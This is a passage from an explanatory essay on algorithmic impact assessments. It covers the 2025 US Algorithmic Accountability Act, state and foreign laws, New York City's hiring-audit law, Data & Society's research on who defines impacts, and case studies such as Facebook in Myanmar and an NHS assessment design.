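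Under this bill, the lender would have to do more than explain why it kept the address data. If a practice affects racial groups differently, the company has to show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. Even then, the practice is unlawful if an alternative would serve that purpose with a smaller difference between groups. The housing group's recommendation, which the lender could keep in its files under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, might be used as evidence against the lender. The bill also gives individuals a right to sue.

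The company first decides for itself whether harm is plausible. If it decides that harm is not plausible, it sends that finding to the FTC and needs no outside evaluation. Otherwise, it must hire an independent auditor. The official text (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the company to give the FTC the full evaluation within 30 days and publish a summary, from which it may remove trade secrets. The company must also take reasonable measures against the harms the auditor identifies and certify that the algorithm is unlikely to cause harm or an unjustified disparity.

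The auditor must not have worked on the algorithm or have a financial stake in the company beyond the audit fee. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worried AI Now. A lender that wants to avoid an audit also has an incentive to conclude that harm is implausible, although the FTC would at least have its explanation on file.

### The arguments over the Accountability Act

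The sponsors argue that companies are automating life-changing decisions without checking the results. Wyden said that algorithms "can be as discriminatory as the humans they have begun to replace", because people build them and supply their data. He denied that the bill was meant to slow adoption, and said he wanted companies to examine their own technology closely. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, in a statement released by Clarke's office, emphasised the gap in information between companies and the people they judge. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, has supported the bill since 2019.

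In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New (2019) argued that the first version of the bill would discourage useful software. His main objection was that a risky decision is equally risky whether a person or an algorithm makes it, so a law should cover both or neither. The current bill would require companies to compare new software with the process it replaces, which should reveal cases where the software is fairer. It still would not address discrimination by loan officers who don't use software. One reason to treat software differently is that a single flawed model can repeat the same mistake for every applicant at every lender that buys it.

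New also complained that the 2019 definitions were too broad. Under them, a clothing shop that used customers' gender to plan its floor space could have needed an assessment. The list of critical decisions excludes that example, but the Senate's definition of a system remains very wide, and "employment" and "workers management" could cover much ordinary office software.

The burden on companies is harder to judge until the FTC writes its rules. New pointed out that companies update software constantly and cannot reassess it after every minor change. The 2025 bill tells the FTC to consider this burden and to advise companies on which systems to assess first, but it does not define when an updated tool counts as a new one. The Civil Rights Act is clearer because it requires a new evaluation only after a material change or for a new use, and that evaluation can be limited to what changed. The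 2025 bill also has no equivalent of Canada's impact levels, so companies could face the same basic list of tasks for a tool that sorts routine requests for internet service as for one that helps to decide on surgery, unless the FTC wrote separate rules.

New's alternative was to make assessments voluntary and reward companies that did them well. If the FTC later found harm, such a company would have 30 or 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. This would give companies a real incentive to do assessments while sparing firms with harmless software. But a company that expected bad results could skip the assessment and hope that nobody else looked for problems. New also wanted companies to publish their assessments with secrets removed, which neither the 2019 bill nor the current one requires.

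The current bill is most open to criticism for relying on self-assessment. The lender chooses the tests, decides what counts as good performance and writes the report. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one possible form of consultation. Selbst, who proposed impact statements for the police, has since examined how companies can absorb such duties into their own routines. The sponsors can reply that the FTC would receive test results, which it could compare across lenders, and that it could penalise a company that broke the reporting rules. Both replies depend on the 50 technologists having time to examine more than the summaries.

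### Laws that passed

Colorado came closest to enacting the sponsors' idea. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that use high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to complete an impact assessment every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The assessments would stay with the company unless the state attorney general asked for them. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. At the end of 2025 the duties had not yet taken effect, and legislators still had a session in which to rewrite them.

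California privacy regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require many businesses to weigh privacy risks against benefits before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. They must send the state privacy agency basic information and an executive's attestation, with the first filings due in April 2028. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full report.

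South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and treats loan screening as a high-impact use. It requires companies only to "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights in advance. Public bodies are supposed to favour assessed products, which gives companies that want government customers a commercial reason to do an assessment.

It is too early to know how companies respond to these duties. The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the software.

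A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's ratio is 0.75. The audit does not have to cover disability or age, or test whether the tool can identify good workers. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

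For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such software and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, because the law lets employers judge whether they are covered and does not require them to publish that judgement. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have a similar problem, since a lender that decided it was not covered would send no report.

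The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that some of the silence did hide violations. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, perhaps partly because rejected candidates rarely know that software screened them. Complaining was also difficult. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

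## Who defines an impact and who judges it

New York City's bias audits of hiring software cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Two works from 2021, the conference paper *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* and Data & Society's longer report *Assembling Accountability*, examine who makes such choices. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish wrote both as researchers at Data & Society, an institute in New York. Both works compare algorithmic impact assessments with older assessments of effects on the environment, human rights, privacy, data protection and city budgets.

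### Harms and impacts

In the paper's hiring example, the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job, and the impact is the difference between a hiring tool's error rates for men and women. An assessor can measure that difference without meeting any applicants. But a smaller impact does not always mean less harm. If the tool wrongly rejected 10% of qualified men and 18% of qualified women, the employer could close the gap by adjusting it to wrongly reject 18% of the men too, which would not help any of the women.

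Software can also do harm without making mistakes. Facial recognition errors have led police to arrest the wrong people and have locked drivers out of the apps they work through. A more accurate system would prevent these harms, but would also make it easier for police to identify everyone at a demonstration, or for a stalker to find a victim. Data & Society calls this the "specification dilemma". An accuracy test can only detect harms caused by errors, so a system could pass it while people stayed away from protests for fear of being recognised.

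The central claim of "Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability: The Co-construction of Impacts" is that people decide what counts as an impact and who must answer for it in the same process, which the paper calls co-construction. If a law makes the vendor of a hiring tool responsible, the obvious thing to measure is the software's error rate. If it makes the employer responsible, an assessment could also cover what managers do with the scores. If nobody is responsible for where the job was advertised, the assessment will probably leave out people who never saw the advertisement.

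Metcalf and colleagues see this pattern in American research on fair algorithms, most of which compares the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. They attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit legal liability and agencies wanting to show compliance. Fewer measurements exist for other kinds of harm, which makes those harms harder to include in an assessment.

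In another example, from 2016, the council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large development. Its consultants expressed the effects on schools, policing and jobs as costs and revenues for the city. This let the council compare very different effects, but a child's worse education would count only as far as it changed the city's budget.

Harms, such as an applicant losing a job, are real whether or not anyone measures them. The argument is that institutions act on what they have agreed to record, so the choice of measurement partly determines whom they protect.

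### Actor and forum

The authors take their definition of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. The authors add that the forum should be outside the actor's organisation and have the power to demand changes.

In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It paid consultants to assess the environmental effects, but the Bureau of Land Management judged the assessment and decided whether to grant the permit. A company that voluntarily audits its own software has no such outside judge, so under a definition of accountability that requires one, it is not accountable, however honest the audit.

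Some evidence suggests that companies will change without a forum. In the Gender Shades project, researchers tested commercial facial recognition systems and found the most errors on darker-skinned women's faces. A follow-up study a year later found significantly less bias in those systems than in others the project had not tested. No regulator had ordered the improvement. Data & Society replies that public attention is fickle and that outside auditors cannot see how a company designed its system. Gender Shades also exposed an embarrassing error that was easy to measure, and publicity may do less about harms that are harder to summarize in a headline.

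### The ten components

The paper identifies ten components found in every type of assessment it covers. The table groups them in pairs and lists some of the ways each pair can fail.

| What has to be settled | Components | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Source of legitimacy; actor and forum | The law is too vague, or the forum has no power |
| Timing | Event that triggers the assessment; time frame | Organisations use exemptions, or assess too late to prevent harm |
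| Openness | Public access; public consultation | Secrecy or jargon hides the findings, or officials ignore the comments |
| The work itself | Method; assessors | A fixed checklist misses new harms, or assessors go easy on a client |
| Results | Impacts; harms and redress | The measurements leave out what people suffer, and those people have no way to report it |

A failure in one component can undermine the others. If a law requires an assessment but lets companies decide what a good one contains, they develop their own idea of compliance, which the forum may come to accept. Even an independent forum offers little protection if it judges companies by standards they wrote themselves. The legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh use the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations a law is supposed to control end up defining what it requires.

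Taking part in a public consultation takes time, which Data & Society says organisers should recognise and sometimes pay for, and speaking up can be risky for vulnerable people. Some communities will not know that a system could harm them. An agency can therefore hold a meeting open to everyone and still hear mainly from people who have time and know the subject.

### Facebook in Myanmar

An assessment of Facebook in Myanmar has been cited as an example of how the impacts an assessment identifies can differ from the harms people suffer. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of a key role in the conflict because it had let users spread hate speech. In 2018 the company hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights there. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), its staff visited Myanmar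 twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

BSR grouped its findings under seven headings, including security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, it listed the risk that Facebook would fail to remove accounts that incited violence, and under standard of living, opportunities such as developing online commerce. Metcalf and colleagues object that these categories describe the state of abstract rights rather than what happened to people. They found the word "genocide" only twice in the assessment, once about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once about remedies for victims. Data & Society adds that BSR never used the word "refugee" or a synonym. BSR's four-page executive summary does not name the Rohingya.

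BSR's method helps to explain the gap. It ranked each impact partly by how many people it could affect and how seriously, but also by how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much influence the company had. Facebook's responsibility therefore helped determine which impacts came first, which is an example of co-construction. BSR also said that it was not on a fact-finding mission about human rights violations. UN investigators were doing that work, and *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that BSR's report "neatly sidesteps" the difficult questions the investigators had raised.

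Facebook was both the actor being held to account and the forum judging it. It commissioned BSR's assessment, decided whether to publish it and chose which recommendations to follow. It published the report, a step that has been called unusual. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) agreed on the company's behalf that it had not been doing enough before 2018. BSR had recommended that Facebook give evidence to any international body set up to investigate violations. Facebook (2018) later updated its announcement to say it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018. The assessment may have contributed to that decision, but it came after the refugees had fled and gave them no way to require anything of Facebook.

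### Three designs compared

The 2021 paper applies its ideas to AI Now's framework, an early version of Canada's directive and the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act. It does not assess the 2025 bill or Canada's current rules. In the table, italics mark judgments from that paper, and the other entries are new.

| | AI Now's framework | Canada's current directive | 2025 US Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
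| Who must act? | *The public agency* | *The federal department* | Large companies that use software in critical decisions, and firms that supply them |
| What triggers the duty? | A plan to adopt a system, even a free one | Designing a system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Deploying a covered system, with a new report every year |
| What does the public see? | *The assessment*, in time to comment on it | *The assessment*, but with no comment period | A short repository entry without the test results |
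| Who can demand changes? | *Voters and the courts* | The Treasury Board | The FTC and state attorneys general, if a company breaks the rules |
| What redress follows? | *Public pressure or a lawsuit* | The person can contest the decision in her own case | Nothing for individuals under the bill, though other laws may help |

Data & Society thought that AI Now's framework would mainly address secrecy in government, and that advocates would still have to use what they learned to fight harms such as biased policing. Data & Society also described the start of public procurement as the trigger for an assessment. That description is too narrow, because AI Now's process would also have covered a tool that New Orleans received for free.

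One criticism of Canada's questionnaire is that it could not serve as a forum, partly because yes-or-no answers do not show how officials reached them. This is fair to the questionnaire but too harsh on the current directive as a whole, which requires the Treasury Board's approval for Level IV systems. The people affected still have no part in the judging.

One criticism of the 2019 US bill was that it would "lack teeth", because companies could keep their assessments private and no forum would examine them in public. The 2025 bill partly addresses this by making the FTC an outside forum, but the regulations would determine what the FTC could do about a company that accurately reported a harm and did little about it.

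### Can unequal parties reach a consensus?

In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021), Watkins, Moss and colleagues deliberately recommend no single arrangement of the ten components. They expect harms to differ between fields such as hiring and facial recognition, and they point out that environmental assessment developed through decades of lawsuits, regulation and research. They also acknowledge a lack of evidence on whether AIAs would be effective, or even desirable.

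Metcalf and colleagues argue that no single party knows enough to list the impacts. Regulators lack close contact with the communities affected, companies tend to measure what their products already record, and outside auditors cannot see the design documents. Metcalf and colleagues also describe a logical problem they call the "assessor's regress". Checking whether an assessment missed a harm requires another assessment, which may have missed one too. In their view, the regress can end only when these parties agree, in a forum they accept as legitimate, that an assessment has covered enough.

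A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the argument for involving several kinds of expert in an assessment. The tool scores reports of suspected abuse to help hotline staff decide which ones to investigate. One research team checked whether it predicted equally well for different racial groups. Two ethicists assumed that families would mostly experience further contact with the agency as support. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks then talked to families and found that some avoided asking for help because they feared each contact would raise their score. She also pointed out that the tool predicted the agency's actions, such as placing a child in foster care, rather than abuse itself. An assessment by the first team alone would have missed both problems.

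The case supports wide consultation much more strongly than it supports requiring consensus. A company has the data, the engineers and the lawyers, and it may be able to keep its system running while the discussion continues. If everyone must agree before anything changes, the company can veto any change. The paper warns that the people who suffer most are often those with the least power over an assessment. It calls for communities to be paid for their expertise, but does not say what should happen when the parties cannot agree.

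Congress created the duty to assess environmental impacts before experts had agreed on methods, and agencies decided on permits even when people still disagreed. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar approach for algorithms, in which lawmakers impose the duty first and then help experts and communities develop the measurements. They accept that companies will do some of the assessing, but think the worst case is that companies "get to choose the metrics".

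This approach depends on people being able to challenge bad assessments. Lawsuits helped define an adequate environmental study, although the authors note that American courts often failed to protect minority communities. In its 2025 railway ruling, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, so lawmakers could not rely on courts to raise standards for algorithmic assessments in the same way unless a new law explicitly gave them that role.

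### Selbst's case for an imperfect duty

Andrew Selbst, who had earlier proposed impact statements for the police, considered the company's role in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He notes that only a system's developers have much of the information an assessor needs, so the company will always have some discretion and the law will need its cooperation. But the company also wants to make money and avoid liability. If an engineer writes down that a hiring tool may disadvantage women, a rejected applicant's lawyer could later use the document in court. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer vaguer wording, and the form could still look complete.

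Selbst separates two aims of an AIA. One is to make developers think about social effects early enough to change the design, though he expects companies' incentives to make this difficult at first. The other is to produce a record of what developers decided and why. Such records can be useful even if compliance is patchy, because regulators can learn from them how companies build these systems and write better rules. He also hopes that documentation will gradually become part of the industry's culture.

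To improve the records, he suggests fitting the duty to the way developers already work. Regulators could ask for information at "pause points", the stages of a project when a company can most easily provide it. This is in tension with the warning from Moss and colleagues, since a duty built around a company's routines may also adopt its measurements. A rule could address both concerns by letting companies decide how to collect the information but not which harms to look for. The regulator would also need to see the records, but the 2025 Senate bill would leave most of them with the company.

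### The NHS and the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, designed an AIA for the National Health Service (NHS). The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) concerns the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed collection of medical images. Teams that wanted the images for purposes such as research or training a medical product would have to complete the assessment.

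The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out the steps of an assessment. A team first completes an exercise reflecting on its own project, then joins a participatory workshop. A decision on access to the data follows. The assessment becomes public, and the team continues to review it. The NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI* says that developers would engage with patients as part of the process.

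The design has an unusually strong forum because the committee can withhold images that a developer needs. This was part of the design's appeal. techUK's *Event round-up*, a trade association's account of a talk by the designers, says the existing procedure for granting access provided a "ready-to-use accountability mechanism". The committee would have less power over a company that already had enough images, and perhaps over any team once it had the data.

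The designers reviewed earlier work on AIAs and interviewed twenty people before developing the process. The NHS AI Lab later described a trial involving a database of Covid-19 chest images. The institute's report is a proposal, so it can show how to connect an assessment to a real decision but not how often patients' comments would change a project.

Data & Society tested a different part of its own argument, that affected people can help identify harms, through the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which it launched in May 2023. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes three pilots, which covered city government in San José, support for people facing gender-based violence in South Africa, and a commercial wellness service in San Francisco. The lab reports that talking directly with affected communities revealed specific risks, and that participants did not need technical knowledge of AI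 to challenge a system.

After 18 months of pilots, the lab published a guide for organisations without large technical teams. In the guide, Data & Society suggests that these organisations can assess a system before using it, mainly by talking to the people it will affect. These conversations may reveal that a project rests on a mistaken idea of what people need, which comparing error rates would not show. They are less suited to finding small differences in error rates, because individual users could not notice them. The evidence is also limited to the lab's own account of three projects, and organisations that agree to a pilot may be more willing to listen than most.

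Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the team had begun calling its work "impact engagement" instead of impact assessment. The San José pilot also showed how little control an assessor has over what the public knows. The lab was still assessing the city's computer vision project, which used software to interpret images, when a front-page newspaper article revealed the project's existence. Data & Society's *Laboratorio de Métodos de Impacto Algorítmico*, the lab's page in Spanish, recounts the episode in a note on the uses and limits of algorithmic impact assessments.
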